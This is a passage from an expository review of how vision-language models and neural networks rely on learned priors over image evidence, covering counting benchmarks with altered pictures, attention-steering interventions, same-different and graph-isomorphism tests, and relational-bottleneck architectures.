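Vo and colleagues built VLMBias, a test that uses neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" To make the animal pictures, they had one model list 100 well-known animals. An image generator then drew each animal from the side and added one leg. People checked the results and kept 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The team also used image generators for the logos, but wrote code to draw the flags, game boards, optical illusions and grids.

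The tests covered five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered pictures, all five identified every subject and gave the correct count every time. The table shows their average percentage accuracy on the test pictures.

| Domain | What the team changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Logos | Elements such as stripes or circles on shoe and car logos | 6.13 |
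| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced, in Western or Chinese chess | 26.25 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | Half altered so that the well-known answer is wrong | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern around it | 22.44 |

The average accuracy over the seven domains is 17.05%, but the illusions inflate it. The questions about them are yes-or-no, so guessing would get half right, and half of the illusions are unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

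Across all domains, 75.7% of the models' answers matched the error that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. For the animals, 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. The grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. The team invented the patterns, so no model could have learned them beforehand, yet 56% of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the neighbouring cells.

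Some of the pictures are hard for reasons other than a misleading prior. The models did much worse on car logos (0.44%) than on shoe logos (17.57%), probably because a car's logo takes up so little of the picture. Counting the lines on a Go board, which normally has 19 in each direction, is laborious in any case. The animals are a better test of the prior's effect because they have only a few legs, which people can count almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

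Image encoders also seem to register the extra leg. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the encoders' features, and it determined the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. As with the angle of a rotated photograph, the information can be present in the features without appearing in the model's answer. However, the five main models are closed, so this result must come from the encoders of other models. All the pictures of five-legged mammals are edited, so the classifier might detect traces of the editing instead of the leg.

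The team also asked the models directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and asked equivalent questions for the other domains. The models answered correctly for all of the original pictures but only 25.11% of the altered ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer was "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture. A model that always said "yes" would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures, whatever its expectations about animals.

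### Backgrounds and longer reasoning

Removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, from 17.05% to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background makes the models more likely to give the usual answer. The share of usual answers fell by 40.58 points, almost twice the gain in accuracy, so many answers must have changed from the usual number to another wrong one. For the animals and logos, the team cut the object out of its surroundings. For the drawn pictures, they sometimes altered the design so much that it no longer closely resembled the original flag or board. The gain therefore reflects both hiding the context and making the subject less recognisable.

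Some of the models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as this reasoning got longer, then fell. But the models set the length of the reasoning themselves, and it may have been longest for the hardest pictures, so the fall does not show that extra reasoning caused the errors. The share of usual answers kept falling as the reasoning got longer, which suggests that the longest attempts failed for reasons other than the prior.

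A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge the picture became more accurate the longer it used these tools. But it used them on only 29.66% of the questions, and its overall accuracy rose by just 1.9 points. Asking models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image also did little to help. GPT-5 and Grok-4, both newer than the five main models, had similar difficulties.

### Altered pictures with small counts

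Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, designed a test in which counting would seldom be the obstacle. An image generator drew an ordinary subject, then changed the number of one part while keeping the rest the same. A parrot might get four legs, a T-shirt four sleeves or a spider only four legs. The team checked each of the 554 image pairs by hand and mostly kept the numbers small. Each question had four possible answers, including the true count and the usual count.

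The benchmark first appeared in May 2026, and a revised version includes models released later. Its 16 models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5% after seeing each picture for a few seconds. The human scores use the majority answer from 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes, but they show that the altered pictures are clear.

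On the altered pictures, the models chose the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. The usual count therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with 33% if errors had fallen evenly on the three wrong options.

The models wrongly gave the usual number more often when the generator had removed a part, such as a leg (64–67% of cases), than when it had added one (22–36%). If the same held for bridges, a model would be more likely to overlook the missing cables of a suspension bridge than an extra tower.

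Accuracy also varied by subject, from 20% for insects and other crawling creatures to 82% for housing. This is probably partly because some features are more firmly expected than others. One housing example is a cottage with three chimneys instead of one, which is not very strange, whereas a spider with four legs contradicts something that nearly every text about spiders mentions.

The two closed models in the comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, are among the newest. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two much smaller open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%), did better on the altered pictures. A high score on ordinary pictures evidently doesn't show whether a model counts what is actually in the picture. However, Alzahrani and colleagues switched off reasoning for all 16 models, so these are not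 the best scores Luna and Sonnet 5 could achieve.

### Attempts to make the models look

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of reducing the errors. The table gives the average gain in accuracy on altered pictures, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Gain | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 4.3 | 16 |
| Warn the model that some images have unrealistic counts | 4.3 | 16 |
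| Switch on reasoning | 3.8 | 4 |
| Increase attention to the parts to count | 3.3 | 14 |

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must be recognising the subject from the picture and not just from its name. Blurring the surroundings helps a little, as removing the background does, because both make the subject harder to recognise. The models can still recognise the animal from a visible feather or hoof.

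The last intervention works inside the language model. As the model produces an answer, units called attention heads collect information from the image patches and the words of the question. A head gives each patch or word $j$ a score $z_j$, and softmax turns these scores into shares of the head's attention, as it turns a classifier's scores into probabilities.

In two models the team examined, the patches containing the altered part received more attention when the model answered correctly than when it answered incorrectly. The difference was 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma-3-4B. The team then added $\log\alpha$ to the scores of those patches, with $\alpha$ set to 2 or 3, which multiplies $e^{z_j}$ in the softmax formula by $\alpha$. If the patches had 10% of a head's attention, setting $\alpha$ to 3 would raise their share to 25%, because $0.3/(0.3+0.9)=0.25$. In some settings,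 the team also blocked attention to the rest of the image.

This adds no information to the picture, so the 3.3-point gain is evidence that the models were not making full use of information they already had. But the method corrects only about one error in fifteen, even though people had marked the relevant area of each picture and the team reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Unless there are much better ways of redirecting attention, too little attention to the right place can explain at most a small part of the failure.

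### Why the two benchmarks disagree

VLMBias and CounterCount differ in too many ways for their scores, 17% and 49.5%, to show that models improved greatly in a year. VLMBias includes small badges, crowded chessboards and boards with many lines, and it changes most things by a single unit. CounterCount has mostly small numbers, and many of its changes are larger, such as a giraffe with five heads.

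Offering a choice of answers raised accuracy only slightly. Picking at random from four options would give 25%, but when Alzahrani and colleagues removed the options and asked for a number, average accuracy on altered pictures fell only from 49.5% to 46.8%.

The contrast is greatest for animals with an extra leg, on which the VLMBias models scored about 2%. CounterCount's models did better on added parts than on missing ones, so the low score can't be explained by the leg being added rather than removed. Legs may be harder to count than chimneys or sleeves. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Gemma-4-31B counted legs correctly 40.9% of the time on a mixture of ordinary and altered animals. The same model scored 64.6% on CounterCount's altered pictures alone, which cover many other kinds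 of part.

The models also differ. VLMBias's main results come from five closed models from 2025, while CounterCount mostly tests open models, several of them from 2026. Running the same models on both sets of pictures would show how much of the gap comes from improvements in the models.

### Blue strawberries

For some features, models usually answer according to the picture rather than what is typical of the object. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, recoloured objects that have a well-known colour, for instance making a strawberry blue. They also made pairs of pictures that reversed the usual difference in size, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. They tested three open models with about 7 billion weights each: LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

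When asked questions like "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right for 82–84% of recoloured objects and 82–87% of ordinary ones. When asked "What color are most strawberries?", they were right 84–87% of the time with an ordinary picture but only 38–47% with a recoloured one. Their mistake was to give the colour in the picture instead of the usual colour, the opposite of their mistake with five-legged dogs.

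One plausible reason for the difference is that a blue strawberry is blue all over, so nearly every patch of it is evidence against "red". An extra leg occupies only a few patches, and the model must also distinguish it from the other four legs to count it. In Bayesian terms, the colour may be much stronger evidence than the extra leg.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the image prevails. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers $h_l$. Normally only the last list determines the next word. The team applied the model's final steps to the earlier lists as well:

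$$p_l=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\sigma(h_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ rescales the list and $W_U$ converts it into a score for every word, so $p_l$ gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at layer $l$. When LLaVA-Next was asked about the colour of most strawberries and shown a recoloured picture, the usual colour often gained probability in the middle and later layers before the colour in the picture overtook it near the end.

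The team describes this as a general pattern in which models rely on memory first and the image later, but the three models fit it to different degrees. The more probable of the two colours changed at least once for 58% of pictures in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. For most pictures, then, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro each favoured one colour throughout.

To control which answer prevailed, the researchers compared the model's internal state when it received the question about "this" strawberry with its state for the question about "most" strawberries. Over $D$ altered pictures, the average difference at layer $l$ is

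$$S^l=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h^{l}_{i,\text{this}}-h^{l}_{i,\text{most}}\right)$$

Adding $S^l$ to the state at a few middle-to-late layers pushes the model towards the picture, and subtracting it pushes the model towards its prior. Addition corrected 92.5% of the colour answers and 74.6% of the size answers that had wrongly followed the prior. Subtraction was less effective, at about 53% for colour and 42% for size. These percentages cover only questions that the models first answered wrongly, so they do not measure how many correct answers the intervention would spoil.

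### Attention heads that favour the image

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, used the WHOOPS! scenes to find which components of a model favour the picture and which favour prior knowledge. GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence for each scene, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, which showed the sun instead, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. When the model had the picture, the usual word was more likely than the word matching the picture in only 27% of the 436 scenes.

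Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring in information from elsewhere in the input, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each position separately. Ortu and colleagues found that the attention heads mostly raised the score of the word that matched the picture, while the MLP blocks often raised the score of the usual word. Both effects were strongest in the last layers. This agrees with earlier research that located much of the factual knowledge of text-only models in their MLP blocks.

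Individual attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT also differed. The team picked the 20 heads, out of 1,024, that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured the usual word. The first group directed about 60% of its attention at the image and the second group less than 30%. When the researchers reduced the first group's attention to the image and increased the second group's attention to the text, the usual word prevailed in 74% of cases instead of 27%. The reverse adjustment lowered the share from 27% to 16%. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect.

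The same intervention raised the figure to 83% in a second model, Gemma3-12B, from a baseline that Ortu and colleagues report as 24% in one place and 18% in another. Suppressing the picture-favouring heads did not reduce either model's accuracy on a standard test of whether objects are present in a photograph. The heads therefore seem to matter mainly when picture and expectation conflict.

These experiments are good evidence that a small set of components can determine the outcome of such a conflict. They don't establish that the same components determine how many legs a model reports. Neither team tested counting, and on both sets of pictures the models' answers usually matched the image without any intervention.

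### Counterexamples in the prompt

Users can show a model examples, though they can't normally change its attention heads. Wang and colleagues placed up to 32 pictures with correct answers in the prompt before the question. The examples for the leg-counting task included both ordinary animals and animals with the wrong number of legs, and the team made each number the correct answer equally often, as far as possible. Four other tasks covered the colours of animals, the shapes of traffic signs, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another.

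Giving a model examples in its prompt also helps diagnose why it fails, because the examples don't change its weights. If a model begins to count correctly after 16 examples, it probably already had the ability to count.

With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-weight version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples taught the models more than how to format their answers, since formatting alone should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture. Four other families of open models, at around 30 billion weights, also improved overall, by between 11.5 and 30.3 points. Small models gained less, and shuffling the examples' labels hardly changed their answers, so they apparently made little use of the examples'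 content.

Part of the improvement may come from a weaker prior rather than closer attention to the picture. Examples in which unusual leg counts are as common as normal ones should weaken a model's expectation of four legs. In the earlier illustration, if the examples reduced the prior odds from 999-to-1 to even, the same 50-to-1 evidence would give "five" a probability of 98%. A weaker prior should also cause a few more mistakes on ordinary animals, and accuracy on those did fall, by 7.0 points for the 32B model and 6.3 points for the 235B model.

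But examples in the prompt also changed how the models used the image. Wang and colleagues used tools that label each image patch with an approximate word, based on the features the model computes for it. With examples, the models paid less attention to patches labelled with the animal's name, such as "peacock", and more to patches labelled "leg". When the team hid the animal-name patches without giving any examples, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding these patches helped more than hiding the same number of other patches at random.

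Vo and colleagues had found that examples of animals with abnormal legs did not help o4-mini, whose output sometimes included doubts about the labels. Wang and colleagues may have succeeded later because their sets of examples were larger and more carefully balanced, or because they used different models. They tested only open models, so it is unclear whether their method would work on the closed models that did badly on VLMBias.

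Examples also helped less with animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer. To test counting of things that have no usual number, the team used pictures of 8 to 16 plain two-dimensional shapes. The examples improved accuracy for some numbers but reduced it for others, including 10 and 15. They can apparently stop a model from giving the usual number when it can count the real one, but they don't fix unreliable counting.

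## Relations between shapes

The number of legs on a dog is a feature of the dog, and a model can check it without looking at anything else in the picture. Being a bridge is a relation, so even a rough definition has to include the two sides $a$ and $b$ that the bridge connects:

$$\text{bridge}(x)\iff \text{for some } a,b:\ \text{gap}(a,b),\ \text{touches}(x,a)\ \text{and}\ \text{touches}(x,b)$$

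The definition doesn't specify a material, so it covers examples made of steel, logs or ants. It is also too broad, since a washing line between two houses satisfies it. Experimenters have mostly studied simpler relations with clear right answers, especially whether two shapes are the same.

### Why stored shapes are not enough

Suppose each of two objects is either square (0) or round (1), with values $a$ and $b$. A network that only adds up evidence from the two objects computes $w_1a+w_2b+c$ and answers "same" if the result is positive. To be right for two squares, it needs $c>0$, and for two round objects, it needs $w_1+w_2+c>0$. Adding these gives $w_1+w_2+2c>0$. To be right for the mixed pairs, it needs $w_1+c<0$ and $w_2+c<0$, which add up to $w_1+w_2+2c<0$. These sums contradict each other, so no weights work for all four pairs. A BagNet, which averages evidence from separate patches,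 has this problem whenever no patch contains both objects.

A network with more layers can do more than add, so it might learn to compare the objects. It might also learn a separate response to each combination, such as "two squares". With 20 training shapes there are 20 matching pairs and 190 mismatched ones, few enough for a network with millions of weights to store. Both strategies work on new pictures of the same 20 shapes, but only comparison works on pairs that include a 21st, because the network has no stored response to those pairs.

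### Same or different

The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), from 2011, contains 23 problems about simple drawings. In the best-known problem, each picture shows two irregular closed outlines in black on white, and the network has to determine whether they have the same shape, size and orientation.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, trained CNNs on all 23 problems. Those about spatial arrangement were easy for the networks, and those about sameness were hard. According to Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, the networks reached up to 75% on new SVRT pictures, where guessing gives 50%, but their accuracy fell when the team enlarged the shapes or placed them further apart. The team concluded that the networks were memorising examples. The drop alone doesn't prove this, since a network that did compare shapes might also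 be less accurate when they are further apart.

The networks may just have been too small. In 2020, Christina Funke and Judy Borowski increased the number of layers from six to 50, which raised accuracy on the SVRT task above 90%. But they tested the deeper network only on SVRT pictures, so either strategy could explain its success.

Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers then trained four CNNs on variations of the task and tested them on new styles of drawing. Quanta Magazine reported that thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from near-perfect to barely above chance. The networks tended to succeed on other shapes that looked much like the training pictures and to fail on pictures made of lines or arrows, according to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023). A person would hardly notice the extra pixel, but a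 filter that learned to respond to one-pixel lines may give a very different output.

Puebla told Quanta Magazine that CNNs were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke advised caution about claims that deep CNNs cannot learn the concept. Adam Santoro of the AI company DeepMind pointed out that neural networks can, in principle, approximate any function. It was unclear whether any practical training would produce the right function.

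### Pretrained networks that generalise

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found training that taught networks a same-different relation that generalised. They made four sets of pictures, each picture showing two objects on a white background. The objects were squiggles like SVRT's, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographs of real objects, depending on the set. Each set used 1,200 objects for training and 100 others for testing. The researchers trained ResNet-50 and vision transformer networks, some starting from random weights, some from ImageNet training and some from CLIP's training on images and text.

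Networks trained on squiggles from random weights performed at chance on new squiggles, which confirms the earlier results. The CLIP transformer did far better. The table gives its median percentage accuracy over five training runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
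| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

After fine-tuning on squiggles, the transformer could compare photographs, but after fine-tuning on photographs it could not compare squiggles. This is probably because mismatched objects in the colour photographs differed in colour, texture and shape, so comparing colours was enough. A network that does this has learned a relation, but one that is useless for squiggles, which are all black and differ only in shape. Tartaglini and colleagues confirmed that transformers tend to compare colour or texture rather than shape, and that CLIP's pretraining weakens this tendency.

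Convolution does not prevent networks from learning the same-different relation either. A ResNet-50 with CLIP's pretraining, fine-tuned on characters, scored between 82% and 93% on the other three sets. A later paper, *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), reports success with meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks to make new ones easier to learn. These results support Funke's caution.

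One of the five runs on squiggles, however, generalised much less well than the others. The test pictures were also new only in comparison with those used for fine-tuning. Even without fine-tuning, a simple linear classifier using CLIP's features scored between 80% and 100%, depending on the set, which means that much of the necessary information came from CLIP's web images, and nobody knows how many of those show matching pairs. In these tests, "same" meant identical in every pixel apart from position, a much narrower relation than the one between a log bridge and a stone bridge.

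### Inside and outside, more and fewer

Sameness might be unusually hard, so *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker et al., 2023) also covers two other relations. The team further trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, on each relation and then changed the shapes.

In the same-different experiment, AlexNet reached 82.2% on new pictures of its 20 training shapes and 58% on new shapes of the same kind. It scored 50% on rectangles because it labelled every pair "same". ResNet-50 barely learned the task. Tartaglini and colleagues got good results from pretrained ResNets, but they used 60 times as many training objects, kept them all at one size and searched through many training settings.

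In the enclosure test, each picture contained one closed outline, 22 broken pieces of outline and a red dot. The networks had to report whether the dot was inside the closed outline. The table gives their accuracy as a percentage.

| Closed outline | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 74.0 | 99.8 |
| Irregular, with more bends | 63 | 76.7 |
| Square | 65 | 59.7 |
| Much larger | 57 | 60.0 |

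Each of the last three tests used only 60 pictures, so a score of 60% is within the range that guessing would produce. ResNet-50's near-perfect training result is therefore little evidence that it had learned enclosure. Baker's team also moved the dot to every position in and around a single closed outline and recorded how AlexNet classified it. The network classified the dot as "inside" almost everywhere within the outline, but also at most positions outside it, including three of the picture's four corners. The single outline should have been easier for a network that had learned enclosure, even though it lacked the broken pieces that all the training pictures contained.

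The third experiment in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* used pairs of polygons with different numbers of sides. AlexNet and ResNet-50 had to answer whether the polygon containing a red dot had "more" or "fewer" sides than the other. In training, the polygons had three, four or five sides, and the networks reached 99.7% and 100% accuracy. When the team doubled the numbers to six, eight and ten, both networks fell to 50%, and AlexNet answered "more" every time.

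A simple shortcut would explain this. In the training pictures, a triangle with the dot always means "fewer" and a pentagon with the dot always means "more". Only a square with the dot requires a look at the other polygon. If all pairs are equally common, a network that ignores the other polygon and guesses about squares is right in

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{5}{6}\approx 83.3\%$$

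of cases. When the team trained only AlexNet's final layer and left its ImageNet features alone, it scored 84.4%. The fully trained networks must have used both polygons, but there are only six combinations to store. Shapes with six to ten sides all look more like a pentagon than a triangle, so a network relying on stored combinations would plausibly answer "more" to all of them.

People learned each task from 150 pictures, with no instructions except whether each answer was right. Their accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount on any of the new shapes, including the polygons with six to ten sides. The groups were small (six people for the first two relations, twelve for the third), so the experiment could have missed a modest fall, but not one as large as the networks'. People already knew what "same", "inside" and "more" mean, so they had to discover which relation mattered,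 whereas the networks had to learn the relation itself.

### One graph in two layouts

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of points called nodes, some of which are joined by lines called edges. A map of an underground railway is one. Moving the stations around changes the drawing but not the graph, as long as the same stations stay joined. Two graphs with nodes $V_1$ and $V_2$ and edges $E_1$ and $E_2$ are isomorphic, meaning the same apart from layout and names, if some one-to-one matching $\phi$ of their nodes satisfies

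$$(u,v)\in E_1\iff(\phi(u),\phi(v))\in E_2$$

The positions of the nodes and the angles of the lines do not matter here, so a model must recover the connections from the picture and compare them.

*Visual Graph Arena* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of graphs with eight or nine nodes. One graph in each pair was drawn with no edges crossing, and the other was drawn in a different standard layout. Half the pairs were isomorphic. In the easy version, the non-isomorphic pairs were chosen at random, so many differed in obvious ways. In the hard version, the two graphs in each non-isomorphic pair had the same number of edges, and the same number of edges met at corresponding nodes.

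Fifteen people, most of whom needed an explanation of the terms, each answered four questions per version. They got 57 of 60 right on the easy version (95.0%) and 55 of 60 on the hard one (91.6%). Four of the five vision networks in the study stayed near chance (50%) on both versions after training on more than 120,000 pairs. The fifth, SigLIP, reached 54.4% on the easy version. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received no special training, also scored near chance.

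The training and test pairs used the same two layouts, so unfamiliar layouts can't explain the vision networks' failure. The networks apparently never learned the task, not even by counting lines, which would have given the right answer for many of the easy pairs. In another task, networks trained on randomly laid-out graphs had to find the length of the shortest route between two marked nodes. ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, scored 73.3% on new graphs in the training layout, and 82.4% and 73.3% in two unfamiliar ones. Changing the layout therefore didn't lower its score, but it remained well below people, who scored at least 98% throughout.

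Of the models that answer in words, only o1 did better than chance on any task. It scored about 66% when asked whether a graph contains a closed route that visits every node once. Babaiee and colleagues traced this to graphs in which some node has only one line, which immediately rules out such a route. Without those graphs, o1 was near chance. It also found two-step routes more often (69%) than one-step routes (28%), which they interpret as "pseudo-intelligence". But a model that sometimes overlooks a line would also miss one-step routes, because it would look for a detour between neighbouring nodes.

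### Results from 2026

*GraphVerse* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, August 2026) gave newer models a harder test. In one task, a model receives pictures of two graphs and must find the largest piece they share and match its nodes. The team also edited the pictures, for example by flipping or swapping patches, so that the model had to reconstruct the drawing first. People were right 84% of the time. Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 7%, Gemini 3 Pro 6% and GPT-5.2 2%.

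These scores aren't comparable with those from Visual Graph Arena, where a guess is right half the time, because here a guess is almost never right and an answer that misses the largest common piece by one node counts as wrong. The models could still read much of a single picture. When asked which nodes were connected to both of two given nodes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 86% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Sun and colleagues sorted three models' errors by hand across all the tasks and attributed about half to reasoning about the picture, and the rest to misreading it or to reasoning in text.

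Qwen3-VL-8B got none of the two-picture questions right at first. It was then trained on 3,500 examples with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and got between 16% and 18% right. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both have successors, which may score higher on this test.

The difficulty may not be entirely visual. In *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026) gave graphs as text to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The models rejected 91.5% to 100% of pairs that were not isomorphic. But when the second graph was a copy of the first with its nodes renamed, they recognised at most 39.2% of the matches, and Gemini recognised almost none. A program that always answered "different" would score 100% on the first test and 0% on the second, so the high rejection rates are not evidence that the models compared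 the graphs.

Thushalika and colleagues asked the models for an immediate answer, with no written reasoning, and didn't test pairs of identically labelled graphs. Without that control, it is unclear whether the models had trouble with renamed nodes or generally tended to answer "different". The models were also older or smaller, so the experiment doesn't show what the leading models of 2026 can do with time to reason.

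### Passing on only comparisons

One remedy for a network that tends to store shapes is to keep them from reaching the part that makes the decision. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) use the term "relational bottleneck" for any mechanism that passes on only the relations between objects. A design called CoRelNet does this in three steps.

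1. An encoder turns each object $x_i$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x_i)$.
2. The network compares every pair of objects by multiplying their lists number by number and adding the results, which gives the inner product $r_{ij}=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$.
3. A second network receives the table of comparisons $R$ and nothing else, and produces the answer.

Take the sequence dog, cat, dog, which has the pattern ABA, and suppose that the inner product is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The table for ABA, and the table for the pattern ABB (dog, cat, cat), are

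$$R_{\text{ABA}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad R_{\text{ABB}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The sequence plane, car, plane gives the same table as dog, cat, dog. The second network receives the same input for both, so it can't respond to them differently. Whatever it learns about dogs and cats therefore applies to planes and cars.

An earlier design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), takes the objects one at a time. It stores each object's list in a memory, with a separate code that does not depend on the object's appearance. When the next object arrives, the network compares it with the stored ones and retrieves the codes of those that match. Only these codes reach the part of the network that produces the answer. In one experiment, networks were trained on 5 of 100 objects and tested on the other 95. Only the ESBN generalised well,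 although several standard designs had succeeded when trained on all 100.

Comparing objects is not enough for a network to generalise well. An older design, the Relation Network, also examines every pair of objects, but its general-purpose layers can pass on details of the objects along with the comparison. Webb and colleagues report that it tends to learn shortcuts from those details and generalises less well.

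The remedy requires each object to be supplied separately, but a photograph doesn't come divided into objects. It also assumes that the comparisons contain everything the answer requires, so a bottleneck that passes on only whether objects are the same would be useless for telling a dog from a cat. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes relations with knowledge of particular things, and suggest a bottleneck that lets some of that knowledge through.

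The encoder must also work on objects it has never seen. If it gave similar lists to two different new shapes, the table would record a match and the second network could not correct it. For a bridge, the table would have to record that $x$ touches each bank and that the banks are apart. A bridge of logs and a bridge of ants would then produce the same table. But the encoder would first have to detect that a chain of ants touches a bank, so it would have to solve part of the generalisation problem itself.

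The relation "touches" holds in both directions between two shapes, but "is larger than" and "crosses" do not. An ordinary inner product gives the same number in either order. The Abstractor uses two encoders, so $\phi(a)\cdot\psi(b)$ can differ from $\phi(b)\cdot\psi(a)$. A network needs this asymmetry to register which shape fills which role.

### Building in a symmetry

A second remedy uses knowledge of which changes don't matter. A symmetry of a task is a transformation that leaves the rule unchanged. For example, moving a dog across a photograph is a symmetry of recognising dogs, and convolution builds this symmetry into the network.

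J. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, applied this idea to a puzzle by the psychologist Gary Marcus. A network must copy a five-digit binary number. It trains only on even numbers, such as 01010, which end in 0, and is then tested on odd numbers, which end in 1. People find it trivial to copy the odd numbers after seeing only even ones.

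In an ordinary network, each input digit $x_j$ has its own weight $w_{ij}$ to each output digit $i$. After an error $e_i$, training changes the weight in proportion to

$$\Delta w_{ij}\propto e_i\,x_j$$

The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so $\Delta w_{i5}$ is always 0 and the weights from that digit keep their random starting values. Over 100 runs, networks trained this way copied all the even numbers but only 12% of the odd ones.

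Mitchell and Bowers then used a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position. Learning to copy a 1 in the second, third or fourth place therefore also changes the weights that handle the fifth. The network copied every odd number correctly. Sharing weights ruled out solutions that treat the last digit differently. It gave the network no new abilities, since an ordinary network could hold the same weights.

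The designer has to know in advance that the same rule applies at every position, and the constraint is harmful when it doesn't. For example, only the last digit determines whether a number is odd. Mitchell and Bowers also built a convolutional network that tells ABA from ABB in sequences of made-up words absent from training. The symmetry in that task is between words instead of positions, so they had to analyse the task again and build a different network.

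For graphs, the symmetry is the renaming of nodes. Graph neural networks combine information from a node's neighbours in a way that ignores their order, for example by adding it up, so that a renamed copy $\pi(G)$ of a graph $G$ gives the same output:

$$f(\pi(G))=f(G)$$

Such a network can't make the mistake the language models made with renamed copies. It could still give the same output for two different graphs, since even a network that gave one output for every graph would satisfy the equation. It also needs a list of nodes and edges as input, and extracting that list from a drawing is part of what Visual Graph Arena tests.

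The two remedies are closely related. Applying the same rotation $Q$ to every object's list of numbers leaves the inner products between the lists unchanged, since $(Qa)\cdot(Qb)=a\cdot b$. A relational bottleneck therefore builds in a symmetry between sets of objects that look different but whose members are related to one another in the same way.

Nobody can write down the transformation that turns the Golden Gate Bridge into a chain of ants, so a designer can't build it into a model like a shift or a renaming. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) instead trains a model to judge photographs as similar when the relations in them are similar. Image encoders alone proved insufficient, even after further training, so the researchers used a vision-language model. They argue that encoders emphasise the visible attributes of things, and that recognising a relation often requires knowledge of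 the world, which a language model has acquired from text. Judging whether two squiggles match requires no such knowledge, but a model may be unable to tell from a photograph of ants across a gap that the ants in the middle are holding still so that others can walk over them.

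## The same parts with their roles swapped

The ants that hold still and the ants that walk over them look alike but fill different roles. Similarly, a road over a river and a canal over a road both include a road, water and a structure that holds one above the other, but the road and the water swap positions. Order matters for "above" but not for "touches", so a model can detect every part and the relation "above" in both scenes and still confuse them if it doesn't track which part is on top.

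### Adding up the parts

Suppose a network represents road, water, top and bottom with the lists of numbers $r$, $w$, $t$ and $b$. If it represents a scene by adding the lists for everything in it, the road bridge gets $r+t+w+b$ and the canal bridge gets $w+t+r+b$. These sums are equal, so no later layer that receives only the sum can determine whether the road or the water is on top.

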